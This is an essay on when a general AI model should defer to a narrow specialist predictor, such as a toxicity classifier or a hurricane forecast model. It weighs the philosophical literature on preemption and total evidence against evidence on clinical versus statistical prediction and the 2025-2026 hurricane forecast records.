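# When a general AI model should defer to a specialist predictor over its own knowledge

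## What carries over from trust in human experts

A general AI model, here, is a language model with broad knowledge that can call other programs and must give the final answer itself. Some of those programs are specialist predictors, narrow trained models that each answer one kind of question, such as whether a comment is toxic (rude or abusive) or where a hurricane will make landfall. When a predictor's answer contradicts what the general model believes, the general model has to decide how far to defer, which means letting the predictor's output settle, or largely settle, what it believes or does. Calibrated deference goes as far as the predictor's reliability on that kind of case warrants, and no further.

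Long before neural networks existed, philosophers wrote about deference with a layperson facing a doctor, an engineer or an expert witness in mind. Much of their work applies just as well to a general model and a specialist predictor. Most of the parts that don't apply depend on the expert being a person.

Work on human experts separates questions that are also worth separating for AI models. Grundmann, in *Experts*, asks what an expert is, how laypeople can identify one, and how much weight they should then give to the expert's word. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, divides the field in much the same way. The question of weight has its own literature, and its boldest answer is preemption, the view that an authority's judgment replaces one's own reasons. But a general model has to be able to identify good specialists first, because no rule about weight will help it if it cannot tell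 a good toxicity classifier from a bad one.

### Status and reliability

Worsnip's *Deference to Experts* contrasts two conceptions of expertise. On the status conception, an expert on a subject is anyone the public treats as an authority on it. On the reliability conception, an expert is someone with a track record of being right about it. Status is easy to see but unsafe to follow, since charlatans can have it and, as Grundmann notes, unrecognised geniuses lack it. People who defer want reliability, which is hard to judge. Drawing on Elijah Millgram and Thi Nguyen, Worsnip explains that to check whether someone's past statements were true, you need your own way of finding out the truth about the subject. If you have that, you are nearly an expert yourself and have little need to defer.

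Elizabeth Anderson, by contrast, holds that laypeople can easily identify trustworthy experts on a subject like climate change. Worsnip observes that her criteria are largely marks of status, so they won't persuade anyone who already distrusts the institutions that grant it. He tentatively suggests a compromise of treating people as experts if they have the public standing and there is no strong positive reason to think them unreliable.

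That compromise is tolerable for people, who usually had to satisfy examiners and colleagues to gain their standing, but it is a poor default for software. A predictor's status may come from a famous developer or a journal paper, but it may also come only from a confident description in the list of tools the general model can call, and anyone can write such a description. The reliability conception is easier to apply to predictors than to people, because a developer can test a classifier in an afternoon on ten thousand old cases with known answers, far more than a cardiologist could review in that time.

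### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) is the standard treatment of how to identify an expert. Goldman considers a novice who hears two putative experts contradict each other and has to decide which to believe, without time to become an expert. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: each side's arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

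Goldman's novice has no opinions on the subject, or none he trusts, while a general model usually has a prior, a probability it gives an answer before it sees the specialist's output. Evidence from outside the general model's own opinions still matters for judging the specialist. If the general model grades the specialist by how often the two agree, as it naturally might, it marks the specialist down whenever the specialist is right and the general model is wrong, and those are the cases that make the specialist worth calling.

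A predictor is less likely to provide arguments than any other kind of evidence. Its output is typically a number or a set of coordinates, with no premises to examine, and often its developers cannot supply an argument either. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), which presents the company's cyclone model, describes it as an open research question how the model forecasts so well from data on a 28-kilometre grid, far coarser than the grids of traditional models.

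Goldman also allows novices to use arguments indirectly. A novice who cannot follow the premises may still notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other never manages a rebuttal, and may take this as a sign of greater expertise. Goldman warns that polish can mislead. This evidence is nearly worthless for choosing between a language model and a predictor, because only the language model can write arguments, and it can write fluent ones for nearly anything. A general model that wrote out the case for each side and chose the better one would tend to favor its own answer.

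Agreement looks more promising, since it costs little to call a second predictor. Goldman shows when this helps. Suppose a toxicity classifier X flags 80% of toxic comments and 20% of harmless ones. A flag from X is then four times as probable if the comment is toxic as if it is harmless, and that factor of four, the likelihood ratio, measures how far the flag should move anyone's belief. If a second classifier Y flags the comment too, the ratio for both flags together is four multiplied by

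P(Y flags, given that X flags and the comment is toxic) ÷ P(Y flags, given that X flags and the comment is harmless).

If Y repeats X's flags 95% of the time whether or not the comment is toxic, this fraction is 1 and Y's flag adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a Y a "non-discriminating reflector". If Y repeats 90% of X's correct flags but only 30% of its false alarms, the fraction is 3 and the combined ratio rises to 12.

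Some independence is a fair assumption among human experts. Worsnip cites Jennifer Lackey's point that experts do at least some checking of each other's work before passing it on. Predictors don't check each other this way. Two classifiers trained on the same labelled comments can share mistakes even if neither copied the other. Goldman raises a similar worry about experts who have all absorbed the views of a common third party. A general model that polls five tools and counts their votes may therefore be treating the influence of one training set as five independent judgments.

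Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because established experts grant a degree when they find the candidate's methods and beliefs acceptable. The near equivalents for predictors are journal publication, benchmark rankings and adoption by a serious institution. These usually depend on someone having measured the predictor's accuracy, so they are useful mainly when that measurement is unavailable.

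The predictor seems to come out best on interests and biases. It earns no expert-witness fees and has no reputation to protect, but the people who publish its accuracy figures may have both money and reputation at stake. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A vendor's benchmark calls for similar caution. A predictor can also be biased in the statistician's sense, with errors that lean in one direction. This bias needs no motive, and one can measure it and subtract it.

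### An audited record: the 2026 hurricane season

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. He answers the worry that only an expert could check them by noting that a statement a novice can't judge at one time can be obvious at another. In 2000, an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone outside there on that day will be able to tell. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have a method the novice lacks, and the novice can conclude this without learning the method.

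Hurricane forecasts fit the pattern almost perfectly, except that the delay is days instead of a century. Google DeepMind's cyclone model has been forecasting in public for two seasons. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, has been comparing its forecasts and everyone else's with what the storms did. WPLG Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reports that, by his figures for 2025, DeepMind's model was the best in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, for track (where the storm goes) and for intensity (how strong its winds get). WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives his 2026 results through September 6. The model predicted track better than every other publicly available model, and it beat the Hurricane Center's official track forecast by as much as 30% at five days.

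Hurricane Isaias hit Destin, Florida, in October as a Category 2 storm. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the DeepMind model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead. The main American and European physics-based systems put landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late.

This is about as good as a track record gets, and it still takes some care to read.

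Trust in a specialist applies to particular questions. The DeepMind model only matched the official forecast on intensity (wind speed) in 2026, and the best results came from HCCA, an aid that blends several models and corrects their biases as it goes. A general model relying on the 2025 figures would therefore have picked the wrong specialist for intensity a year later. WPLG Local 10 describes the 2025 track forecasts from the European forecasting centre's AI model as very promising, but its intensity forecasts as worse than simple climatology, which is what storms do on average. The model's developers have since found a correction that cut the intensity error by a factor of three when they applied it to the 2025 storms.

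A specialist predictor's track record also belongs to a particular version, and it is evidence about the next version only to the extent that the two behave alike. Google DeepMind, for example, has released both the cyclone model behind its published results and a later update, and an experimental third generation was running by September 2026.

The sample is also smaller than the number of forecasts suggests. In 2026 the Atlantic had 10 named storms and the eastern Pacific had 20 (Commander, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*, 2026). There are dozens of forecasts for each storm, but a model that gets the steering winds around a storm wrong will tend to make several bad forecasts in a row, so the number of independent tests is closer to 30 than to the number of forecasts. Only one of the Atlantic storms became a hurricane (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026), in a year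 with a very strong El Niño.

The auditors also have ties to the model. Google DeepMind lists Franklin and Wallace Hogsett, whose company did the Isaias analysis, as co-authors on its *Nature* paper about the model. These ties matter less than a referee's ties to a human expert would, because the forecasts were public before the storms arrived and a sceptic can redo the comparison.

The official hurricane forecast has high status but isn't always the most reliable, which would matter to a general model asked where a storm is heading. Franklin's track figures for two seasons running don't support the claim by the National Weather Service, the Hurricane Center's parent agency, that its official forecast is more skilful and consistent over many storms than any individual model. However, the agency's forecasters knowingly give up some accuracy for steadiness. For Hurricane Lowell, which sideswiped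 Hawaii in September, the DeepMind model had the lowest track errors overall but shifted from run to run, and Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. For an official deciding whether to order an evacuation, that steadiness may be worth a few miles of error. A general model also can't treat agreement between the two forecasts as independent confirmation, because the Hurricane Center has drawn on the DeepMind model for its official forecasts since 2025 (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

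Few specialists' predictions can be checked as decisively as a forecast of a storm's landfall. A laboratory can eventually check a predicted protein structure, at some expense. But no later event shows whether a comment was toxic. The best available standard is human raters' judgment, so an audit of a toxicity model measures its agreement with the raters.

### Expert, authority or instrument

A record like this does not make the forecasting model an expert, according to Ferrario, Termine and Facchini's *Experts or Authorities?* (2024). They argue that expertise requires a relation with understanding, which accuracy alone does not provide. They are responding to scholars who had argued that highly accurate AI systems deserve the standing of experts, and that people would then be obliged to rely on them. According to *New Publication*, a notice of the paper from the Institute of Biomedical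 Ethics and History of Medicine, AI can hold at most a weak authority in certain contexts, and the proper bearer of expertise is a hybrid of human and AI.

The understanding requirement is open to challenge. Grundmann gives the example of the mathematician Ramanujan, who solved hard problems correctly without having proofs. Grundmann holds that Ramanujan lacked understanding in the relevant sense, but that lay mathematicians should clearly have deferred to him anyway. He also describes Max, who knows no mathematics but has a brilliant friend who immediately answers all his questions. Max is nearly always right, but he is not an expert. A specialist predictor looks rather like Ramanujan, and the general model that passes on its answers looks like Max.

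Boisseau (2026) argues against comparing AI systems with human experts at all. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the comparison was meant to show only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that "scientific instrument" and "expert" need not be mutually exclusive. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls some systems "Artificial Epistemic Authorities" because they have proved reliable. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, class medical AI as one of the doctor's tools because it supplies accurate correlations, while medicine also requires knowledge of causes. Their reason is a good one when the question is what a treatment would do, but it is much weaker when the question is where a storm will be on Friday.

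Majszak and Sartori seem to be right here, at least for present purposes, because authority requires less than expertise. Jäger treats authority as a relation in which one party is in a substantially better position than another, in some domain and at some time. A source that is right 80% of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. A predictor can meet this standard without understanding anything, and it can meet it for one general model but not for a stronger one.

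The label does affect the kind of trust involved. People trust an instrument through calibration, in which someone compares its readings with known values and measures the error. On one family of views that Jäger surveys, a person who tells you something also gives an assurance and takes over the burden of checking, so you may refer any challenge back to them. That kind of trust depends on the teller being sincere and answerable. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, notes the widely held view that trust, as opposed to mere reliance, is possible only between agents who can be held accountable for what they do.

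Unlike a human expert, a specialist predictor cannot give assurances or be held accountable. This matters little for forming a belief, since a well-audited prediction can be better evidence than a sincere opinion. But the general model and the people who deploy it always remain responsible for checking. If a county emergency manager asks why the answer was Destin and not somewhere farther west, somebody has to be able to produce the record, not just cite the tool.

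## The case for replacing one's own judgment with the specialist's

If a track record shows that the specialist has been right more often than the general model on questions of this kind, preemption requires the general model to give the specialist's answer and put no weight on its own reasons.

### The thesis and the track-record argument

Preemption began as a theory of law and government. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority serves the people under it by weighing the reasons that apply to them and issuing a directive, which they follow in place of those reasons. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, quotes Raz's usual test of legitimacy, which is that people are likely to comply better with the reasons that apply to them by following the directives than by trying to follow the reasons directly. Raz thought expert advice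 worked the same way. If you ask an expert but then rely on your own assessment of the evidence, you get no benefit from having asked.

Linda Zagzebski made this a general theory of belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. She says you should treat someone as an authority when you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out yourself. Their belief then gives you a reason to believe the same thing, and this reason replaces your other reasons rather than adding to them. Jäger extends the rule to degrees of belief. If a toxicity classifier gives a comment an 80% probability of being toxic and the general model's prior is 30%, preemption requires the general model to adopt 80%, so even moving to 75% would violate the rule.

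The main argument for this comes from Raz and concerns track records:

1. On this kind of question, the authority is right more often than you are.
2. If you always adopt the authority's answer, you will be right exactly as often as the authority is.
3. If you weigh the authority's answer against your own reasons, you will sometimes keep your own answer. In those cases the authority is more likely to be right than you are.
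4. So every time you overrule the authority you lower your expected accuracy, and only complete replacement brings you up to the authority's level.

Suppose a classifier labels 900 out of 1,000 comments correctly, a general model labels 700 correctly, and both are right about 650. They disagree on 300 comments, of which the classifier is right about 250 and the general model about 50. Both are wrong about the remaining 50. If the general model always defers, it gets 900 comments right, compared with 800 if it keeps its own answer in a random half of the disagreements.

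But if the general model overrules the classifier only 40 times, and picks those cases well enough to be right in 30 of them, it scores 920. Step 3 is true of disagreements on average but can be false of a particular one. The argument therefore also needs the premise that you can't choose when to overrule the authority well enough to be right more than half the time. Reasoning about averages can't establish that premise, but psychologists have been collecting relevant evidence for almost a century.

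### Experts against formulas

In 1928 the sociologist Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. He took 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable for each parolee. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists did slightly better than the tally at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the tally gave a prediction for every case.

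In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of students' grades with those of an equation that had two inputs, an aptitude score and high school grades. The counsellors had both inputs, along with more test scores, an eight-page form about the student's life, and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with a formula's. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all of them, once a statistician had corrected the one study that Meehl had scored for the experts. By 1996 Grove and Meehl had counted 136 studies, on subjects from psychiatric diagnosis to business failure. Treating any gap smaller than that between 50% and 60% correct as a tie, they found that 64 studies favoured the formula, 8 favoured the experts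 and 64 were ties. The 8 had nothing obvious in common, so they don't identify an area where experts should trust their own judgment. In most of the 136 studies the experts had more information than the formula, and in none did they have less.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the fuller report of the same project, reports that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, and experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. The experts' level of experience made no difference to these results. Experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, so having information that the formula often lacked doesn't seem to have helped them much.

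In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout turn these findings into what they call the Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling: for problems of social prediction, a statistical rule is at least as reliable as a human expert with the same evidence, and typically more reliable. Their examples from outside psychology include a formula that predicted auction prices of mature Bordeaux better than expert tasters did.

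A current language model may be much better at combining evidence than a prison psychiatrist was in 1928. Clinicians made a similar argument for themselves, and Grove and Meehl replied that if only one or two clinicians in a hundred beat the formula, a clinician who claims to be one of them needs a track record to show it. It seems fair to require the same of a general model.

These studies mostly compare experts and formulas working separately, whereas a general model sees the specialist's output before it answers. There is less evidence about people in that position, but it also favors deferring. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) describes a study of the diagnosis of progressive brain dysfunction in which a formula was right in about 83% of new cases. Experienced clinicians got 58% right on their own and 75% when they could see the formula's conclusion,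 so they would have done better by copying it. The official hurricane forecasts may be a milder example, since they drew on the DeepMind model but predicted track less accurately than it did.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI systems. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to beat both when the person was more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The experiments came out between 2020 and 2023, so the AI systems are dated, but the pattern still suggests that being good at a task and knowing when to overrule someone else on it tend to go together. A general model that calls a specialist because the specialist is better is in the position of the less accurate person, so it is likely to overrule the specialist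 at the wrong times.

A later trial found an even larger gap. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, gave medical scenarios to about 1,300 members of the British public. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group without them. Failure to defer explains only part of this gap, since people often left out symptoms when they described the case. But the models still mentioned a relevant condition in most conversations, and many people left it out of their final answer.

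### The broken leg

Even Meehl thought there were times to ignore the formula. He imagined an equation that gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight. Then you learn that the professor has just broken a leg. You would be right to drop the prediction, even though the equation has an excellent record and you have none.

A broken leg is a good reason to override an equation that predicts moviegoing because it has features that most hunches lack. The equation has no input for it, and it is too rare to have affected the data behind the equation. Anyone can check whether it has happened, and its effect on moviegoing is so strong that nobody needs a statistical study to estimate it. A clinician's feeling that a patient is "more resilient than the test suggests" has none of these features, and in practice, clinicians who are free to make exceptions make far too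 many.

The distinction also applies well to general models. Suppose a toxicity classifier takes a single comment as input and flags one that contains a vicious insult. The general model has the whole thread, which shows that the commenter was quoting the insult to report it to a moderator. This context is a broken leg because the classifier never received it. A mere impression that the wording sounds playful would not count as one, because the classifier processed the same words and has a better record of judging them.

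### Reasons the specialist does not have

Defenders of preemption accept the broken-leg case, and Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* builds it into the theory. The paper also gives an argument for preemption that doesn't rely on averages. An expert has probably considered all the relevant evidence that a layperson has, and has weighed it better. If the layperson adds that evidence to the expert's verdict, the verdict will shift at least slightly, and the shift is probably a mistake because it comes from counting some evidence twice or weighing it badly.

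Grundmann attaches three conditions. The layperson must have no reason to think that they have evidence on the subject that the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on reasons from outside the expert's field, or that the same evidence could rationally support more than one answer. He thinks typical encounters between laypeople and experts meet all three.

The first condition is much less likely to hold for specialist predictors than for human specialists. We can reasonably assume that a cardiologist has thought of whatever a patient read online, but not that a classifier has considered the rest of the thread when its only input is one comment. The condition is easier to check for a predictor than for a person, though, because a developer can list exactly what the predictor's inputs are. A weather model uses far more information about the atmosphere than a language model is likely to know,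 so it comes close to meeting the condition.

Jäger objects that authorities aren't omniscient, and tells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who trained as a pilot. Bocheński calculated carefully that he should pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, said "Nonsense!", told him 5,500 feet was enough, sent him a different way, and took off without explaining. Bocheński did as he was told. But the instructor may never have considered Bocheński's reasons, which may have been good.

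Constantin and Grundmann have a reply for cases where the layperson's method is at least as good as the expert's. Suppose an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye tonight, and you go out under a clear sky and can't see it. They agree that you may use what you saw, but they say the question is then outside the astronomer's expertise, so you aren't weighing your reasons against an authority's. Jäger answers that the astronomer would then also lose authority if you did see the comet, which is absurd. He is right that this is an odd way to describe a successful prediction. Still, everyone in the debate seems to accept the practical advice to look at the sky.

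Dormandy's objection concerns cases where you and the authority agree. Jäger reports her argument in terms of probability. Let *a* be the fact that the authority believes *p*, and let *r* be a good reason of your own for *p*. Then, she argues,

Pr(*p* | *a* and *r*) > Pr(*p* | *a*),

so a person who throws *r* away ends up less confident than they are entitled to be. She assumes that *a* and *r* are consistent, that neither entails the other, and that neither makes the other less likely.

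Beyond those assumptions, Dormandy's inequality requires that *r* add information that the authority's statement leaves out. If the authority states a well-calibrated probability of 80% that already takes *r* into account, learning *r* should leave you at 80%. Human experts' statements often do leave information out, because "I believe it" doesn't show how strongly they believe it or why. So does the output of a classifier that returns only the word "toxic". An obvious threat in the comment suggests that this flag is more likely than most to be correct, even though the classifier had the same text. If the classifier outputs a calibrated score, the general model has less to add.

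Jäger's earlier paper, *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), adds that a good authority helps you see where your own reasons went wrong instead of only replacing them. A specialist predictor can't do this, because a score of 0.8 doesn't show which of the general model's considerations was mistaken. Grundmann suggests that laypeople first adopt the expert's answer and then work through the problem without relying on it. If they regularly reach the same answer as the expert, they have become experts themselves. A general model could do this by logging its own answer before each call to the specialist and using the specialist's answer in the meantime.

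### Bad authorities and absurd answers

Jennifer Lackey's objections concern bad authorities. People who grow up among terrorists or white supremacists will choose their authorities accordingly, and may conscientiously judge that believing them is the best route to the truth, which is enough to pass Zagzebski's test. If the authority's word then replaces all their other reasons, they have no way to discover the mistake. Jäger notes that one can avoid this problem by defining authorities as people who really are in a better position, but he admits that this doesn't help anyone who has picked the wrong person.

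Strict preemption, in which the specialist's judgment replaces the model's own, poses a serious problem for software. A general model may choose a specialist because of a deliberately misleading tool description, or a tool with a good record may break after an update. In both cases, the first sign of the fault may be that the output conflicts with what the general model knows about the subject, and under strict preemption the model must ignore that conflict.

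Lackey argues this point further with cases in which an expert's judgment is outrageous. Zagzebski's example is a doctor who tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life. Grundmann adds a calculator that displays 2+2=5 and a television forecaster who predicts a rain of potatoes. Zagzebski says you can stop treating the doctor as an authority. Grundmann thinks Zagzebski isn't entitled to this reply, because you would be judging the doctor by your own medical beliefs, which you already set aside when you accepted the doctor's authority.

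Grundmann's solution is to let the expert's judgment replace only your reasons within the expert's domain, so you can still use reasons from elsewhere. You may know that other doctors disagree, spot a contradiction, or know something from another science, such as the fact that potatoes grow underground and so are hard for a storm to pick up. Such reasons allow him to reject the expert's judgment in six of his eight examples. In the other two, people in an isolated community with no access to second opinions would have to believe their doctor about the pills and their pastor's claim that women are morally inferior. Grundmann accepts this because rational beliefs are sometimes false.

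He also argues that a judgment's seeming absurd is a poor sign that it is false, because a correct expert judgment can feel just as wrong to an untrained person as a silly one. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door with no prize behind it, and the contestant may switch to the remaining door. Switching raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, yet about 85% of people keep their first choice.

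Grundmann makes a good point against trusting a feeling, but he also claims that evidence the expert has undercut can never count against the expert. In his example, you see widgets that look red, and a trustworthy colleague tells you that the light is red. Their looking red is then no longer evidence that they are red, however vivid the color. That is correct, but if one of the widgets looked bright green, you would have good reason to doubt the colleague, because a red light makes that very unlikely. The same reasoning applies to the calculator. A working calculator almost never displays 2+2=5 and a broken one might, so the display is evidence of a fault, and you need to know arithmetic to notice it.

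### Whether replacing differs from weighing

Constantin and Grundmann's central idea is that preemption needs no special kind of reason. According to the abstract of *Epistemic Authority: Preemption Through Undercutting Defeat*, learning what an authority believes also gives you reason to think that the belief results from a better evaluation of your own evidence, which makes it irrational to keep relying on that evidence directly. Evidence about the expert is not undercut, so it can still give you reason not to defer, for example if the expert is drunk, outvoted by other experts, or talking about another subject.

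This makes preemption much more sensible, but also very similar to weighing. Someone who weighs all the evidence will also give no further weight to evidence that the specialist's output fully reflects, and will take account of signs that the specialist has failed. The two approaches should differ when you are only fairly sure that the specialist is reliable or has used your evidence. But Grundmann concedes in a footnote that weak evidence of expertise only partially undercuts your own reasons, so you may sometimes reject an absurd judgment just because it is absurd. Partially undercutting a reason is hard to distinguish from giving it less weight.

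His treatment of crowds raises the same doubt. He says that if 1,000 laypeople, each slightly better than chance, independently agree on a sum, their agreement outweighs an expert who is right 90% of the time. But this calculation works only if each layperson's answer counts for a little. If your answer counts for nothing when you are alone with the expert, it is hard to see why it would count when 999 other people agree with you. A defender of preemption could reply that your having reached an answer is separate evidence from your reasons for it. If so, the general model can treat its own answer as the output of one more predictor with a known error rate and combine it with the specialist's, which is still a way of weighing the two.

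Some philosophers therefore defend a weaker version of the thesis or abandon it. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a version that still allows rational disagreement with an authority, but only in a narrow range of cases. Jarczewski (2025), in *Making sense of epistemic authority*, asks what duties towards experts would remain without preemption. Lange thinks that even an authoritative AI system's outputs should be weighed with all the other evidence.

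As a theory of what evidence supports, preemption looks like a special case of weighing, where the specialist's output already contains whatever one's own evidence could add. It works better as a rule for reasoners who weigh evidence badly. The clinicians who saw the formula's diagnosis could override it when they had a good reason, but they would have been right more often if they had always followed it. A strict rule causes errors when the reasoner knows a decisive fact that the specialist missed, and prevents errors when the reasoner only imagines one. For a general model, the case for strict preemption therefore depends on how often the model is right when it makes an exception.

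## The case for weighing the specialist's output with everything else known

The main rival to preemption is the total evidence view, which holds that an authority's judgment is one reason among others, perhaps a very strong one, and that you should believe whatever all your reasons together support. Suppose a toxicity classifier gives a comment an 80% chance of being toxic, and the general model's prior is 30%. Preemption requires the model to adopt 80%, but the total evidence view allows 79%, 50%, or even a number above 80% if the model has further evidence that the comment is toxic. The view's main weakness as a guide to action is that it doesn't by itself determine the number.

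Lackey, Dormandy, Dougherty and Jäger have all defended versions of this view for human authorities, and Lange adapts it to AI. He argues that when an AI system qualifies as an authority, users should treat its output as a "contributory reason" and combine it with their own reasons instead of giving those up.

### What opacity changes

Lange thinks that three standard objections to preemption grow stronger when nobody can see how the authority reached its answer.

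Any authority can overlook something a layperson knows. Lange worries that people will miss this with an AI system, because its excellent statistical record and lack of visible reasoning encourage them to assume that it already accounts for their reasons. Preemption can also keep people deferring to a bad authority. A human expert who goes wrong may hesitate, contradict himself or break the rules of his field, and outsiders can notice. Lange says AI systems give few such signs, and some also select what their users see. Finally, preemption requires people to give up their own grounds for a belief. Someone who defers to a human expert can usually reconstruct and adopt some of the expert's reasoning, but a doctor who defers to an opaque diagnostic system has only its verdict to replace her own reasoning.

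Some of these worries apply more than others to a general model that calls a specialist predictor. The worry about being trapped is mostly about people who get much of their information through AI, and nobody relies on a classifier that way when it scores one comment. Some predictors also show how uncertain they are, since a score of 0.52 indicates more doubt than a score of 0.98 if the scores are calibrated. Losing the grounds for a belief matters most when the aim is understanding. A general model that only has to label a comment can do without them, although a moderator who hears the appeal may want some. The worry about overlooked reasons applies best, because a predictor's inputs are so narrow.

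But opacity also makes the specialist's output harder to weigh with other evidence. A human expert who scored a comment could say whether they had accounted for its sarcasm. If the general model can't tell whether a specialist's score already reflects the sarcasm, it doesn't know whether adjusting for it would correct the score or count the same evidence twice.

### Four grounds for withholding deference

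Lange turns his view into a rule. Users should withhold deference, or reconsider it, in any of four circumstances:

- **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system.
- **Signs of unreliability:** there is evidence that the system has a systematic bias or keeps making the same errors.
- **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable human or AI system disagrees.
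- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, the user defers.

The European AI model's poor forecasts of hurricane intensity were a reason to doubt its wind speeds but not its track forecasts. When the official forecast and the DeepMind model put a storm in different places, anyone relying on one has an authoritative source that disagrees with it. In the toxicity case, the rest of the thread is new evidence to weigh alongside the specialist's output.

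"Otherwise defer" may not still be a form of weighing. When none of the four circumstances holds, the user's own reasons don't affect the answer, just as under preemption. Grundmann's version of preemption makes similar exceptions, so in ordinary cases the two philosophers would give a general model nearly the same instructions.

One can read Lange's rule as a summary of what weighing usually recommends. If the specialist is much more reliable than you and has used all your evidence, its output should outweigh everything else, so weighing leads you to defer. This reading fits his definition, but it makes the rule too coarse, because you either defer or you don't, while the four circumstances come in degrees. A classifier that misjudges one dialect slightly too often deserves only a little less weight. The rule also gives no guidance on what to believe after withholding deference, and its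 novel-evidence clause could apply to almost every call to a predictor with narrow inputs.

Lange recommends his approach partly because experts who have to watch for these circumstances will keep their skills. That is a good reason for radiologists, but a language model doesn't lose its medical knowledge through disuse. His other argument, that someone must be able to notice when the system can't handle a case reliably, does apply to language models. A general model that passes on outputs without looking at the question can't notice any of the four circumstances. Lange accepts that few current systems meet his standard for authority, though he thinks narrow medical imaging systems come close if they have passed rigorous clinical validation and let clinicians question odd results.

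### Reflection and total trust

To replace the switch with something finer, one needs an exact account of what deferring is. The traditional account is a family of principles called Reflection, which require you to adopt the expert's probability as soon as you learn it. For a single claim *q*, this means:

Pr(*q* | the expert's probability for *q* is *t*) = *t*.

If the forecaster says 75%, you believe 75%, and nothing you knew beforehand makes a difference.

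Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, start from decisions instead. They compare deferring to giving someone power of attorney. You defer to an expert if, whatever the decision, you would rather have it made with the expert's probabilities than with your own. As a formula:

E(the option that the expert's probabilities recommend) ≥ E(any option you could settle on now).

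E stands for the value you expect, calculated with your own probabilities before you hear from the expert. They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition on estimates, which they call Total Trust:

E(*X* | the expert's estimate of *X* is at least *t*) ≥ *t*, for every quantity *X* and every number *t*.

If you learn that the expert's estimate of a quantity *X* is at least *t*, your own estimate must become at least *t* too. The same then holds for "at most". Probabilities are a special case, in which *X* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Learning that a forecaster is at least 75% confident of rain must make you at least 75% confident, but learning that she is exactly 75% confident may leave you with a different probability.

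The condition has to cover every quantity, not only yes/no questions. Dorst and his colleagues found a counterexample to his earlier conjecture that trust on yes/no questions, including conditional ones, would be enough. In it, you assign probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27% to three possibilities, and a gamble pays 29, −3 or −13 respectively. Whatever probabilities the expert turns out to have, the gamble's expected gain under them is at least 0.3. Under your own probabilities, you expect to lose 0.26 by taking it, even though you trust the expert on every yes/no question.

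Dorst and colleagues also prove that you totally trust an expert about a quantity exactly when you expect the expert's estimate to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. They count a measure as reasonable if everyone who uses it expects their own estimate to score better than any other particular number. Expecting the expert to be more accurate on one popular measure, such as squared error, isn't enough for total trust.

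The original reason for giving up Reflection was that experts can be modest, meaning they are not certain that their own opinions are the ones to defer to. If you learn what a modest expert's opinions are, you become certain of something the expert is unsure about, so you can't match all of the expert's probabilities. An older repair, New Reflection, tells you to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning this fact too. But it permits deference to an expert who always favors the false possibility. Suppose you think two possibilities are equally likely, and the expert gives whichever is true a probability of only 20%. Learning the expert's opinion would reveal the truth, so New Reflection holds, but an expert who bet on your behalf would lose every time. Similarly, a general model that knew a classifier's labels were swapped should treat its output as excellent evidence without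 deferring to it.

The usual problem with predictors is that they are good at only one thing. Modesty is seldom the problem, because most assign no probability to their own reliability. Dorst and colleagues call deference local when it covers some questions and not others, as when you trust a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. Local trust applies the trust condition only to quantities that the answer to the question settles. The equivalence with accuracy still holds, because the proof takes one quantity at a time. They also prove that anyone who prefers the expert's decisions on a question trusts the expert on it, and they conjecture the converse. Local trust, they show, is weaker than Reflection even when the expert has no self-doubt.

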